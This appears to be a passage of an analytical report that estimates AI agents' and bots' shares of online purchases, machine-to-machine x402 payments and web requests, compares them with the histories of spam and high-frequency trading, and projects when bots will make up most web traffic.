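The most relevant figure for unattended purchases is one order in 6,150. It is probably too high, because a person may have confirmed some of those orders, but it could be too low if shops mistake many agents for people. Visa could narrow the range, but it hasn't disclosed how many of its 281 billion transactions a year come from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in October that he expected agentic commerce to remain very small relative to Visa's business over the next four quarters.

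### Why count and value diverge

If an agent makes a million one-cent payments, totaling $10,000, and a person buys a used car for the same amount, the agent accounts for 99.9999% of the payments and half of the money spent.

The general relation needs two numbers. If *c* is the agents' share of payments and *r* is the average agent payment divided by the average payment by a person, then

agents' share of value = *c* × *r* ÷ (*c* × *r* + 1 − *c*)

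The research that Mastercard cited implies an *r* of about one half, since agents' share of value was half their share of purchases. Payments between programs are far smaller. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they averaged 5.5 cents over the 30 days to early August 2026. If a person's average online purchase is $55, *r* for these payments is one thousandth.

| Average agent payment ÷ average payment by a person | Agents' share of value when they make half of payments | Share of payments agents need for half of value |
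|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The number of payments counted also depends on how the seller bills. An agent that makes a thousand one-cent queries could appear as a thousand payments under x402 but as a single $10 payment in an MPP session. Dune has a dataset covering both standards, and according to its guide, *Agentic payments*, each row is one settlement on the blockchain, so the dataset leaves out usage metered between settlements.

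### Payments between programs

x402 takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", which web standards set aside in the 1990s. Suppose a program wants a weather forecast from a paid service. The service answers its request with code 402 and a price. The program then repeats the request with a signed authorization to pay in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar. A facilitator, which is a company that relays such payments, checks the authorization, records the transfer on a blockchain (a public ledger) and pays the ledger's fee. No person approves the individual payment.

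Card fees are too high for such small sums. Stripe's standard US rate is 2.9% plus 30 cents, as Jin and colleagues note, so the fee on a 5.5-cent payment would be more than five times the payment. On Base, Coinbase's blockchain, the transaction fee is about a quarter of a cent. *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*, which Visa funded, accepts that stablecoins suit these tiny payments and expects many tasks to use cards as well. Agents mostly buy the use of AI models, followed by data and search, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

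This is a part of the economy where automated payments already dominate by count. Several analysts have measured it:

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | Base, Solana and others, to September 2026 | over 165 million | over $50 million |
| TRM Labs, in Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
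| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 |

OpenZeppelin (2026) cites Keyrock's higher estimate of $73 million across 176 million payments by April 2026. The totals differ partly because nothing on the ledger marks a payment as x402. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted transfers that carried a signed authorization and came through a known facilitator. Without the facilitator requirement, the count would have been only 2.6% higher but the total value 17 times as large, because a few large transfers of other kinds would have been counted.

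Even within x402, a few larger payments account for most of the money. Roy reports in *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* that Chainalysis found 87% of payments on Base were for ten cents or less, while payments above $1 made up 95% of the value.

Running totals also hide a decline. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported in October that payments on Base had passed 138 million. A month earlier, *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) had reported that x402 volume was down 93% in 2026. Both can be right, because a cumulative total never falls. The two academic counts also show a decline. Between Ling's period and Jin's later month, average daily payments fell by about 20%, from about 488,000 to 388,000, and their daily value fell by about 87%, from $158,000 to $21,000.

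### How analysts filter out artificial payments

A payment between two wallets with the same owner looks like any other on the ledger. The facilitator covers the fee, and the fees for all 136.7 million payments in Ling's count totaled only about $356,000. Anyone who gains from appearing to have more activity can therefore generate payments almost for free.

The usual signs of fake trading don't help much with agent payments. Identical amounts at perfectly regular intervals look suspicious on a stock or art market, but a genuine agent may well pay the same tenth of a cent every minute. Ling and colleagues therefore grouped wallets that had a common source of funds or suspiciously similar addresses, then checked whether each payment went to a wallet outside the payer's group.

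| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the payer, or around a fully closed group | 21% | 54% |
| To another wallet in a linked group | 64% | 17% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15% | 29% |

Nearly all of the payments in the first row came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. The second row includes an operator whose 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to its own collecting wallet, which sent 98% of the money back to the original funder.

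Ling and colleagues call only the first row fictitious. Linked wallets might belong to a platform that holds money for many real customers, and the ledger doesn't record what customers received in return. Genuine trade could therefore be as high as $20.3 million, the sum of the last two rows. Only $187,861 is known to have gone to a service listed in x402's public catalog.

Hodge used simpler filters. He removed payments that payers made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million of the $52.7 million. He then used two tests to estimate how much of the remainder came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. In the loose test, he counted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size as an agent. The strict test also required months of activity, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents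 or purchases from more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining value (about $1.9 million) under the loose test and 0.6% (about $154,000) under the strict one.

Hodge acknowledges that both tests assume agents pay varying prices, so they miss an agent that buys the same thing from one service every day. Even if the tests miss nine agents in ten, the strict figure would rise only to about $1.5 million over 16 months.

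These results affect the payments question, one of the four with closing dates. Most payments on x402 are already unattended because it was built for programs, so the question is worth asking only about networks that people also use to shop.

### Forecasts for 2030

Hobart-Williams reports that some analysts expect a market for agent-led commerce of up to $5 trillion by 2030, while others expect a tiny fraction of that. Much of the gap could come from how they define agent-led commerce. The table below applies each of the three shares measured above to worldwide online sales, assumed to be roughly $7 trillion a year, and shows the growth needed to reach $5 trillion in four years.

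| What counts as agent-led | Value today | Total growth needed | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI influenced the sale | $1.2 trillion | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| An agent mediated it | $14 billion | 360-fold | 4.3-fold |
| An agent placed the order | $1.1 billion | 4,400-fold | 8.1-fold |

The first row overestimates the share because it applies a US Black Friday figure to the whole world and year, and the last row assumes that agents' orders are average in size. The differences between rows are far larger than the errors from these assumptions. A forecast of $5 trillion is unremarkable if it includes every sale in which AI recommended something. If it counts only orders placed by agents, they would have to handle the equivalent of about 70% of today's online sales.

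Adobe's AI visits grew 1.9-fold in the latest year. If agent-mediated sales grew at that rate for four years, they would reach about $190 billion, less than a twentieth of the top forecast. The data so far fit the lower forecasts better, though new products can change growth quickly, as Muse did for agents' web traffic in September.

### What a majority would take

The easiest way for agents to make most online payments is to take over small, repeated purchases. Agents made 6 of Ana and Tom's 40 online payments, worth $180 of the $3,000 they spent. If agents had also made 14 of the couple's other purchases, such as cat food and printer ink, at $15 each, they would have made half of the payments but spent only 13% of the money. If agents had instead booked the couple's $1,320 holiday, they would have spent half of the money in only 7 of the 40 payments.

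Across shops as a whole, agents' orders must double between 12 and 13 times relative to people's to rise from one order in 6,150 to one in two. That would require many shoppers to set standing limits instead of confirming each order, and shops to accept orders from agents they now block or can't identify.

Payments between programs could make up most payments by count even if people don't change how they shop. At the daily rate Jin and colleagues measured, x402 on Base handles about 142 million payments a year, so it would have to grow about 2,000-fold to match Visa's 281 billion transactions. At 5.5 cents each, 281 billion payments would total about $15.5 billion, roughly what Americans spent online on Cyber Monday.

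To account for a majority of purchases by value, agents would have to buy expensive things. Electronics, clothing and furniture made up 57.7% of Cyber Monday spending, and people have more reason to check a $1,500 laptop than a printer ink refill. Agents would have to choose expensive items far more reliably than the best model in Visa's test, and buyers would need easy refunds for mistakes. Agents could reach a majority by value sooner in business invoices, because the sums are large and an agent can check a bill against an order a person has already approved.

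## What earlier shifts to automation show

Agents probably still make less than 1% of web requests, so their history is too short to show how quickly their share could grow from 10% to 50%, or where it would level off. Among earlier forms of automation, spam took about two years to grow from 10% to 50% of email, and high-frequency trading took between five and eight years to do the same in US stock trading. Both went above 50%, then later fell back to around half.

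### Email spam

Spam is bulk email that its recipients didn't ask for, and programs send nearly all of it. It made up 8% of email worldwide in September 2001, 18% in April 2002 and over 46% by July 2003, according to *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (2003), the Senate Commerce Committee's report on a bill to restrict spam. Drawing straight lines through those figures gives estimates of 10% in late 2001 and 50% in about September 2003. By these estimates, the ratio of spam to other email rose ninefold in just under two years, from one in nine to one in one, or a little more than threefold a year.

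Spam's share of email depended heavily on where someone measured it. In the spring of 2003, AOL was blocking about 80% of its incoming mail as spam, while spam made up an estimated 24% of the mail arriving at large companies.

Spam's share of email kept rising after it passed half. Senator John McCain told a U.S. Senate hearing in 2004 that estimates ran from 64% to 83%. MAAWG, an industry group of email providers, counted 75% to 80% in 2006, and its *Email Metrics Program* (2009) gives 89% to 92% for 2008. The security company Kaspersky then recorded a fall from 82.2% in 2010 to 72.1% in 2012. TechRadar's *Email spam levels drop below 50 percent for the first time* reports that Symantec, another security company, measured a drop below half in June 2015. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* gives an average of 44.99% for that year, although the share passed half again in November and December.

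| Period | Spam or abusive email | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 8% | Senate Commerce Committee |
| July 2003 | over 46% | Senate Commerce Committee |
| 2006 | 75–80% | MAAWG |
| 2008 | 89–92% | MAAWG |
| 2010 | 82.2% | Kaspersky |
| 2012 | 72.1% | Kaspersky |
| June 2015 | 49.7% | TechRadar |
| 2025 | 45.0% | Kaspersky |

The sharpest drops in spam followed takedowns, but they didn't last. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company that many spammers used. The spam reaching Google's email security service fell by 70%, according to Dark Reading's *Spam Is Making A Comeback, Google Finds*. If spam had made up 90% of email, a drop that size would have cut its share only to 73%, because 27 spam messages would have remained for every 10 ordinary ones. Spammers rebuilt their botnets, the networks of infected computers that send the messages, and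 spam returned to its old volume by late March 2009 (Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009)). After later takedowns of two other hosting companies, volume recovered in less than a month in one case and in two days in the other, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010).

Attacking the botnets themselves may have worked better. Symantec's figure fell from 90% in July 2010 to 70.5% about a year later. Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008* suggests that the FBI's action against two botnets contributed.

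The more lasting cause was probably that spam stopped being profitable for ordinary advertisers. By 2012, nearly every email system had a filter, and Kaspersky found that filters typically caught at least 98% of spam. It calculated that an advertiser paid at least $4.45 for each click from spam, compared with about ten cents on Facebook. Sellers of legal goods moved to legal advertising, but fraudsters had no alternative to spam. Filters also kept most people from seeing that most email was spam. If 72.1% of email is spam and a filter catches 98% of it, spam makes up only about 5% of what reaches the inbox.

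M3AAWG (2014), the same industry group under a new name, however, found that the abusive share of email stayed between 87% and 90% from 2012 to mid-2014. Its count included connections that providers refused before any message arrived. Some of the decline in the security companies' data may therefore reflect spam that was blocked before they could see it.

Gmail began requiring some form of sender authentication only in 2022, although DKIM, a cryptographic signature that verifies which domain sent a message, dates from 2006. The number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). Gmail set stricter rules in 2024 for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day, and in November 2025 it began rejecting more of the mail that breaks them (Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*). Spammers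 can still sign their own messages, and spam's share of email fell by only about two percentage points in 2025.

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act largely because of spam's growing share of email. In the Act, it cited an estimate that spam made up over half of all email, up from 7% in 2001, along with the fraud in most of the messages. The share kept rising despite the law, as McCain's figures for the following year show.

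### High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. Automated trading is broader and also includes the programs a broker uses to split a pension fund's large order into small ones. High-frequency firms made less than 10% of US share trades at the start of the 2000s, according to The Brattle Group's *Trading at the speed of Light* (2011). Markets Media puts the figure at 20% for 2005 and at a peak of 60% in 2009.

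The ratio of high-frequency trades to all others grew sixfold from 2005 to 2009, or about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, high-frequency trading would take five years to go from 10% to 50% of all trades. If its share instead passed 10% in 2000 and 50% in 2008, the rise took eight years, and the ratio grew 1.3-fold a year.

Regulators helped stock trading become automated. Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange did most of the trading in its listed stocks by hand. Older rules protected the prices they quoted, so faster markets couldn't bypass them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission removed that protection for manual quotes in 2005, and its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) describes the change as an important impetus for automation. The exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October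 2009.

Estimates of the peak vary a lot, even though exchanges record every trade. Celent's *Demystifying and Evaluating High Frequency Equities Trading* (2009) put the share at 42%, while others gave 60% for the same year. The Brattle Group's figure for 2011 is over 70%, but it excludes trades that brokers arrange off exchanges.

The share then settled at 48% to 50%, according to an estimate by the research firm Aite in Markets Media's *Spotlight on HFT Dims*. Competition and the rising cost of fast equipment had reduced profits. Advanced Trading cites estimates by Rosenblatt Securities that high-frequency firms traded 3.25 billion shares a day in 2009 and 1.6 billion in 2012, and that their average profit per share halved. If their share of trading fell from two thirds to a half, everyone else's volume stayed at about 1.6 billion shares a day. High-frequency firms had been trading more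 than the market could profitably support. In Europe, high-frequency trading grew from almost nothing in 2005 to 40% of trading in 2010, then fell to 35% by 2014 without reaching half.

The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* recounts that on May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by roughly 1,000 points, its largest fall within a day until then. Prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon. The growth of automation had already prompted the SEC to open a broad review of automated markets in January, but the main new limits came after the crash. Within weeks, exchanges began pausing trading for five minutes in any large stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes. The SEC later replaced the pauses with price bands and ordered a central record of orders. In 2014 it was still planning to require some unregistered high-frequency firms to register.

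None of these rules capped the share of trades that programs could make, and the pauses applied to people's orders as well. This approach is consistent with the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), which found that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions but that some types might worsen periods of stress.

### Automated calls

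Phone call data show why forecasts need caution, though they don't form a reliable series. First Orion, which sells call blocking, found that scams rose from 3.7% of US mobile calls in 2017 to 29.2% in 2018, and it projected 44.6% by early 2019. Fortune's *Next Year, Half of All Calls to Cell Phones Will Be Scams* (2018) reports those figures, but also that First Orion identified only about 12% of 34 billion T-Mobile calls as scams. Neither measure counts automated calls, since a person can make a scam call and legitimate calls, such as pharmacy reminders, can be automated.

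The projection assumed that the industry wouldn't adopt better protection, according to RCR Wireless News' *Scam calls will make up nearly half of calls by 2019*. Whether or not that assumption held, growth slowed. Nuisance calls rose 38% between the third quarter of 2018 and the second quarter of 2019, and high-risk calls rose 28% (GSMA's *Despite onslaught of robocalls*). If First Orion's scam calls had grown by 38% while other calls held steady, their share would have risen to 36%, less than half the projected increase. The ratio of scam calls to others had grown almost elevenfold in the previous year, and one year of such rapid growth is a poor basis for a forecast.

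### What adoption by people implies

Forecasts of agent numbers often start from how quickly people have taken up AI. Weiss and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, claim that generative AI is spreading more than twice as fast as smartphones did, with 2.5 billion regular users after three and a half years. That would mean smartphones took more than seven years to reach the same 30% of humanity. The comparison favors AI because a smartphone cost hundreds of dollars, while people can use a chatbot for free on a phone they already have. The claim also doesn't define regular use, so it isn't clear how often someone has to use AI to count, or whether a person who uses two chatbots counts twice.

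Even if the number is right, it implies little about agents. On the central estimate from usage data, the number of unattended agents has to grow 5,000-fold to match the number of people online. The number of AI users can grow only 2.4-fold before it includes all 6 billion people on the internet:

5,000 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 2,100

The remaining 2,100-fold increase would have to come from agents working longer for each user. Adoption curves don't measure that. They flatten once everyone has the product, even though one person can go on to run fifty agents.

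Adoption could still raise the bots' share of web traffic by reducing the number of pages people visit. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic has fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. If human traffic fell by 40% across Cloudflare's whole network while bots sent the same number of requests, the bots' share would rise from 35.5% to about 48%. The decline isn't general so far, since human traffic to HUMAN Security's customers grew slightly in 2025.

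### How far the comparisons hold

Almost everyone except the spammers gained from stopping spam. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Many agents, by contrast, are sent by customers, and a shop that blocks a shopping agent may lose the sale. The pressure to block these agents should therefore be weaker than the pressure that pushed spam back down to 45%. It may be just as strong for an agent that summarizes a news article for its user, because the publisher pays to serve the page and nobody sees the advertisements.

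Agents also cost more to run than spam bots. Sending a million spam messages cost about $150 in 2012, so a spammer could profit even if almost nobody responded. An agent is more like a trading program in this respect, because it uses a paid model at every step and its owner has a reason to stop it when the work isn't worth the price.

The comparison with trading is weaker when it comes to identity. An exchange accepts orders only from its members and their clients, so investigators can trace an order to a firm. Few of the agent sessions that Arkose Labs saw carried a verified identity. Trading also takes place on a small number of exchanges that can all pause at once, and the web has no similar mechanism. Websites might therefore respond to an incident more slowly and less uniformly than the exchanges did in 2010.

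### Growth rates and ceilings

| Case | Time from 10% to 50% | Yearly growth in the ratio of automated to other | Highest share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | About 2 years | 3.2-fold | About 90% | 45% (2025) |
| High-frequency trading, US | 5 to 8 years | 1.3- to 1.6-fold | 60–70% | About 50% (2014) |
| High-frequency trading, Europe | Never reached 50% | Not applicable | 40% | 35% (2014) |

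Once automation accounts for 10% of requests or payments, these cases suggest that the ratio of automated to human activity grows 1.3-fold to 3.2-fold a year, with a ceiling on the automated share somewhere between 40% and 90%. The ratio of all bots to people has grown more slowly, at about 1.1-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 in the Thales series. The cases don't apply directly to the number of running agents or accounts, because one operator can add thousands of those without sending a message or making a trade.

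The time agents will take to reach 10% is harder to judge. European high-frequency trading went from almost nothing to a 40% share in five years, and scam calls may have passed 10% within a single year. But agents' share of requests is starting much lower than the first nonzero figure published for either.

The ceilings are probably biased upward, because people remember spam and high-frequency trading for how large they grew. There is no well-known data series on automation that stalled at 5%, so agents could level off well below 40% without being unusual.

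## Projecting the shares forward

All bots combined will probably make more than half of all web requests by about the end of 2028. This projection is based on the current automated share and how much faster automated activity grows than human activity. For agents alone, the same method gives dates from 2028 to the 2050s, depending on a growth rate that nobody has measured for long.

### Why log-odds rise in a straight line

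Suppose bots send *B* requests today and people send *P*, and each total grows by a steady percentage every year. After *t* years,

bots = *B* × e^(*g* × *t*)

people = *P* × e^(*h* × *t*)

Here *g* and *h* are log growth rates, meaning the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Growth of 20% a year, for example, is a log growth rate of ln 1.2, or 0.18. Dividing the first line by the second and taking logarithms gives

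ln(bots ÷ people) = ln(*B* ÷ *P*) + (*g* − *h*) × *t*

If *s* is the bots' share, then bots ÷ people is the same as *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), so the left side is the log-odds of the share. It is negative when bots make less than half of requests and zero when they make exactly half. It rises by *g* − *h* every year, which is a straight line, and the time left before it reaches zero is

years to one half = ln((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*) ÷ (*g* − *h*)

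The bots' share follows an S-shaped curve. If the ratio of bots to people doubles every year, the share takes a year to go from 1% to 2% and also a year to go from 33% to 50%. Someone who watches only the percentage sees little change for years and then a sudden jump, even though the ratio's growth rate never changed.

Because only the difference between the two growth rates matters, a 20% fall in human requests brings the crossover closer by the same amount as a 25% rise in bot requests.

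### Bots of every kind

The quarterly figures that TechnologyChecker took from Cloudflare Radar show how the all-request share has moved:

| Quarter | Bots' share of all requests | Bot requests per 100 human ones | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 30.39% | 44 | −0.83 |
| Q3 2025 | 30.13% | 43 | −0.84 |
| Q1 2026 | 30.54% | 44 | −0.82 |
| Q2 2026 | 33.21% | 50 | −0.70 |
| Q3 2026 | 35.49% | 55 | −0.60 |

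Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the log-odds rose by 0.244. At that pace,

ln(0.6451 ÷ 0.3549) ÷ 0.244 = 0.598 ÷ 0.244 ≈ 2.45 years

Counting from the middle of the latest quarter, bots would pass half in early 2029. Their share grew faster in 2026 alone, from 29.55% in January to 36.15% in September. That is a rise in log-odds of 0.30 in eight months, or 0.45 a year. At that rate, bots would pass half around the end of 2027.

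The two dates differ because the year's growth wasn't steady. The share hardly moved until the first quarter of 2026, and more than 90% of the year's rise in log-odds came in the two quarters after that. Starting in January also makes the growth look faster, because January was the lowest month of the year. Starting in February instead moves the crossover from the end of 2027 to May 2028. Leaving out the last week of September, which has an unexplained two-point step, moves it to spring 2028.

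If the step was a permanent change in labeling, it should count as a higher starting point, not as growth. In that case, the bot share began October at about 39.7% and would pass 50% in mid-2028 at the slower yearly pace.

Growth rates from the security companies' customers give later dates when applied to Cloudflare's latest quarterly share:

| Growth rate taken from | Yearly growth in the ratio of bots to people | Bots pass half of all requests |
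|---|---|---|
| Thales, 2019 to 2025 | 1.11-fold | Early 2032 |
| HUMAN Security, 2025 | 1.20-fold | End of 2029 |
| Cloudflare, Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 1.28-fold | Early 2029 |
| Cloudflare, January to September 23, 2026 | 1.48-fold | Spring 2028 |
| Cloudflare, January to September 2026 | 1.57-fold | End of 2027 |

The second half of 2028 is a reasonable central estimate for the crossover in Cloudflare's published share. It gives some weight to both the faster growth of 2026 and the possibility that the September step lasts. If Cloudflare's system misses enough bots that their true share was already 40% in the third quarter, the true crossover would come in spring 2028, even at the slower yearly pace.

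A straight line in log-odds also assumes that the share will keep rising toward 100%. Earlier kinds of automation leveled off at between 40% and 90%. Fitting a curve with a 90% ceiling to the same two quarters moves the projected crossover back by only about a month, while a 60% ceiling moves it back by about a year, to early 2030. If the ceiling is below 50%, there is no crossover.

### Agents alone

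Agents' share of requests is so small that its growth rate matters more than its exact size. If agents made 0.1% of all requests in October 2026, close to the middle estimate of 0.14% from the security companies' data, the numerator of the formula is ln 999, or 6.9.

HUMAN Security (2026) found that agent traffic grew 7,851% during 2025 and human traffic grew 3.10%, so the ratio of agent to human traffic grew about 77-fold. At that rate, the ratio would reach one in about 1.6 years (6.9 ÷ 4.35, where 4.35 is the natural log of 77). If the ratio only doubles each year, it would take about ten years.

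| Yearly growth in the ratio of agents' requests to people's | Where such growth has occurred | Years to half | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | High-frequency trading, on the slower estimate | 26 | 2053 |
| 2-fold | Assumed | 10 | 2036 |
| 3.2-fold | Email spam, 2001 to 2003 | 5.9 | 2032 |
| 4.4-fold | Tokens through Google's APIs, relative to human traffic | 4.7 | 2031 |
| 77-fold | Agent traffic to HUMAN Security's customers, 2025 | 1.6 | 2028 |

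An error in the starting share changes the crossover date less than an error in the growth rate, because the formula takes the logarithm of the starting share but divides the whole result by the growth rate. If agents made 1% of requests in October rather than 0.1%, the crossover would come about three years earlier with yearly doubling and only six months earlier at HUMAN's 2025 rate.

The 1.6-year estimate seems doubtful. Two years of growth at HUMAN's 2025 rate would multiply agent traffic about 6,300 times. Starting from 0.1% of requests, agents would then send about six times as many requests as the entire web does today. Someone would have to pay for the models that drive those agents and the servers that answer them.

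Fast early growth also comes from launches, but a launch of the same size adds proportionally less as agent traffic grows. Muse's launch accounted for much of the eightfold growth in agent traffic between August and October 2026. Repeating that growth every two months for a year would multiply the traffic 262,144 times. Once agents make 10% of requests, a launch would need about a hundred times Muse's traffic to increase agent traffic by the same proportion.

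The first users may also be unusually heavy users, as they were for OpenAI's Codex, so the next 10% of users will probably each add less.

Google's token counts are a better guide to the next few years than agent traffic in 2025, because they start from a large base and reflect computing that customers use. The counts grew about 4.5-fold in a year. Even that rate may be too high for web requests, because agents can read more tokens at each step without visiting more pages.

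### Refused requests still count

Sites turn away a much larger share of crawler requests than they did a year ago. TechnologyChecker found that the share of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network that drew an error code in the 400s rose from 14.39% in the third quarter of 2025 to 37.26% a year later. The share that sites served normally fell from 73.06% to 46.68%. The 400s include "not found" as well as "forbidden", so some of the errors are requests for pages that don't exist. Unless crawlers sent at least 57% more requests, they received fewer pages than the year before.

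Radar counts a crawler's request whether the site serves it or refuses it, so refusals lower the bots' share in the projection only if crawler operators respond by sending fewer requests.

Some AI services keep sending requests after one fails. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran test websites, asked several AI services questions about pages on them, and logged every request that followed. When a page returned "forbidden" or "not found", the fetchers of OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after one request, but xAI's sent between 4 and 14. xAI's fetcher sends a median of six requests for an ordinary question, so refusing it does little to reduce a site's traffic. When a page returned a temporary server error, OpenAI's fetcher sent three to eight requests. None of the services waited when the site's reply specified how long to wait.

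Fetchers can also be hard to block. xAI's fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of its requests by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting companies. Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt, the file where a site lists what automated visitors may read.

Cloudflare's default settings could have a wider effect. Weiss and colleagues describe how these settings have blocked AI training crawlers on new domains since July 2025. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) explains that the September 2026 defaults for pages with ads also cover agents, and treat a crawler with several purposes according to its most restricted one. Owners can opt out, and the effect will grow only as new sites replace old ones.

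Most sites have no special defense. TechnologyChecker detected a product for stopping bots on 5.7 million of 29.9 million live business domains in September, or about 19%. Shopping sites received one in four verified crawler requests that quarter, but retailers were slightly less likely than other companies to have such a product. The product was usually reCAPTCHA, which many sites use only to protect a contact form.

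Blocking will probably slow declared crawlers more than agents, because a site can easily refuse a crawler that identifies itself, but Muse looks to the site like a Chrome browser.

### What a request costs

Unlike blocking, charging gives a crawler's operator a reason to send fewer requests. Cloudflare has been privately testing a system for this, Pay Per Crawl, since July 2025. A site can allow, block or charge each AI crawler that Cloudflare identifies, and a charged crawler receives the "Payment Required" code and a price.

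Matthew Prince told investors in August 2026 that Cloudflare was preparing to charge agents "fractions of a penny" for each request, according to a call transcript published by Earnings Whispers (2026). Cloudflare Radar's *Bot vs. Human* page links to a waiting list for the Monetization Gateway, a service that will let sites charge for pages, datasets or data interfaces through the x402 payment standard.

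Whether such fees would reduce traffic depends on how many pages an agent reads. In the invented household, Ana's shopping agent reads 150 pages on each errand. A fee of a tenth of a cent per page would add 15 cents, which is unlikely to deter someone buying shoes, but it would add $5 to a search of 5,000 pages. In Chowdhury's example price list, agents pay one cent for each premium page. At that price, the two searches would cost $1.50 and $50.

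Running the AI model probably costs more than these fees. The earlier estimate of running agents assumed about 50,500 tokens per step, which would cost 2.5 cents at an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens. That is 25 times the fee of a tenth of a cent. Providers often charge less for text a model has recently processed, but the model would still usually be the larger expense. Cheaper models would increase agent traffic more than small access fees would limit it.

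Browsers are getting cheaper to run as well. Cloudflare claims that Kitesurf, its browser for agents, uses 3.1 to 3.8 times less processor time than Chromium, the software Chrome is built on, according to SentiSense's *Cloudflare Ships Kitesurf, a Non-Chromium Browser Built for AI Agents* (2026). Chromium still displays pages about 1.7 times faster. Using Kitesurf would save an agent's operator some money on servers but wouldn't reduce the cost of the model.

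Cloudflare may also abandon fees per request for some content. In July 2026 it began to turn Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, which pays a publisher when its content appears in an answer. Chowdhury reports that the company is making this change because it considers the number of fetches a poor measure of value. A fee per use would not discourage an agent from opening 5,000 pages and using three.

AI companies can already limit per-request fees by reusing pages. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer one user's question from a copy of a page they fetched for another, and that the copies can stay in use for anywhere from 30 minutes to more than a day. If a hundred people ask about the same news story in an hour, the publisher might receive only one request. Even with this reuse, user-triggered fetches on Cloudflare's network grew more than 15-fold in 2025. Fees would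 give companies a reason to reuse pages more.

### From pages to direct data connections

Agents increasingly get information through data interfaces built for software instead of opening web pages. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports that agents issue 70% of the commands that fetch data through the interface of Stripe, a payment company. At Alpaca, which provides trading interfaces, agents' share of monthly calls rose from under 10% in the last quarter of 2025 to 30% in the first quarter of 2026. About a quarter of developers now design interfaces mainly for agents.

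Several standards support this shift. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes A2A, Google's standard for communication between agents, and NLWeb, a Microsoft project that lets people and programs ask a website questions in ordinary language. Every NLWeb site also works as an MCP server.

A direct connection can let an agent do the same work with far fewer requests. Ana's agent reads 150 product pages to compare running shoes. If the shop's interface returned 100 products at a time, the agent could get the same information in two requests. Anyone counting only requests would wrongly conclude that the agent was doing almost no work.

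Calls to a data interface on Cloudflare's network count toward the all-request share but not the HTML share, and connections that don't pass through Cloudflare count toward neither. Agents' shift to these channels is one reason to expect their share of requests to grow more slowly than their number.

### Fewer human visits

A fall in human traffic would bring the crossover closer even if bot traffic didn't grow. The best evidence on people's behavior comes from a Pew Research Center study that Chowdhury describes. In March 2025, Pew recorded the browsing of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 Google searches. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and people may click less anyway when they ask the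 kinds of questions that produce a summary.

Weiss and colleagues claim that people now spend only 15 minutes of every hour of online searching on the open web. Bandara and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of Google searches end without a click, rising to 93% in AI-based search modes. These figures cover only search, and people also use the web for banking, email, video and much else. As noted above, human traffic to HUMAN Security's customers grew in 2025.

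If human requests shrank by 10% a year beyond what the current trend already includes, the yearly rise in log-odds would go from 0.244 to 0.349, and bots would pass half in spring 2028 instead of early 2029. People could also move from websites to apps and chatbots that send many requests of their own, which would change the HTML share much more than the all-request share.

### Outside forecasts

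TechnologyChecker expects bots to pass 40% of all requests on Cloudflare's network during 2027. It names the series and the year, which makes the forecast easy to check, but doesn't specify whether a single month above 40% would be enough. Extending the yearly change in log-odds puts the crossing around June 2027. If the September step lasts, the share could reach 40% before 2027.

Prince's forecast of a crossover in 2027 is harder to judge because he didn't specify which requests he meant. At the January-to-September pace, the crossover for all requests would come at the end of 2027, which fits the date he first gave in November 2025.

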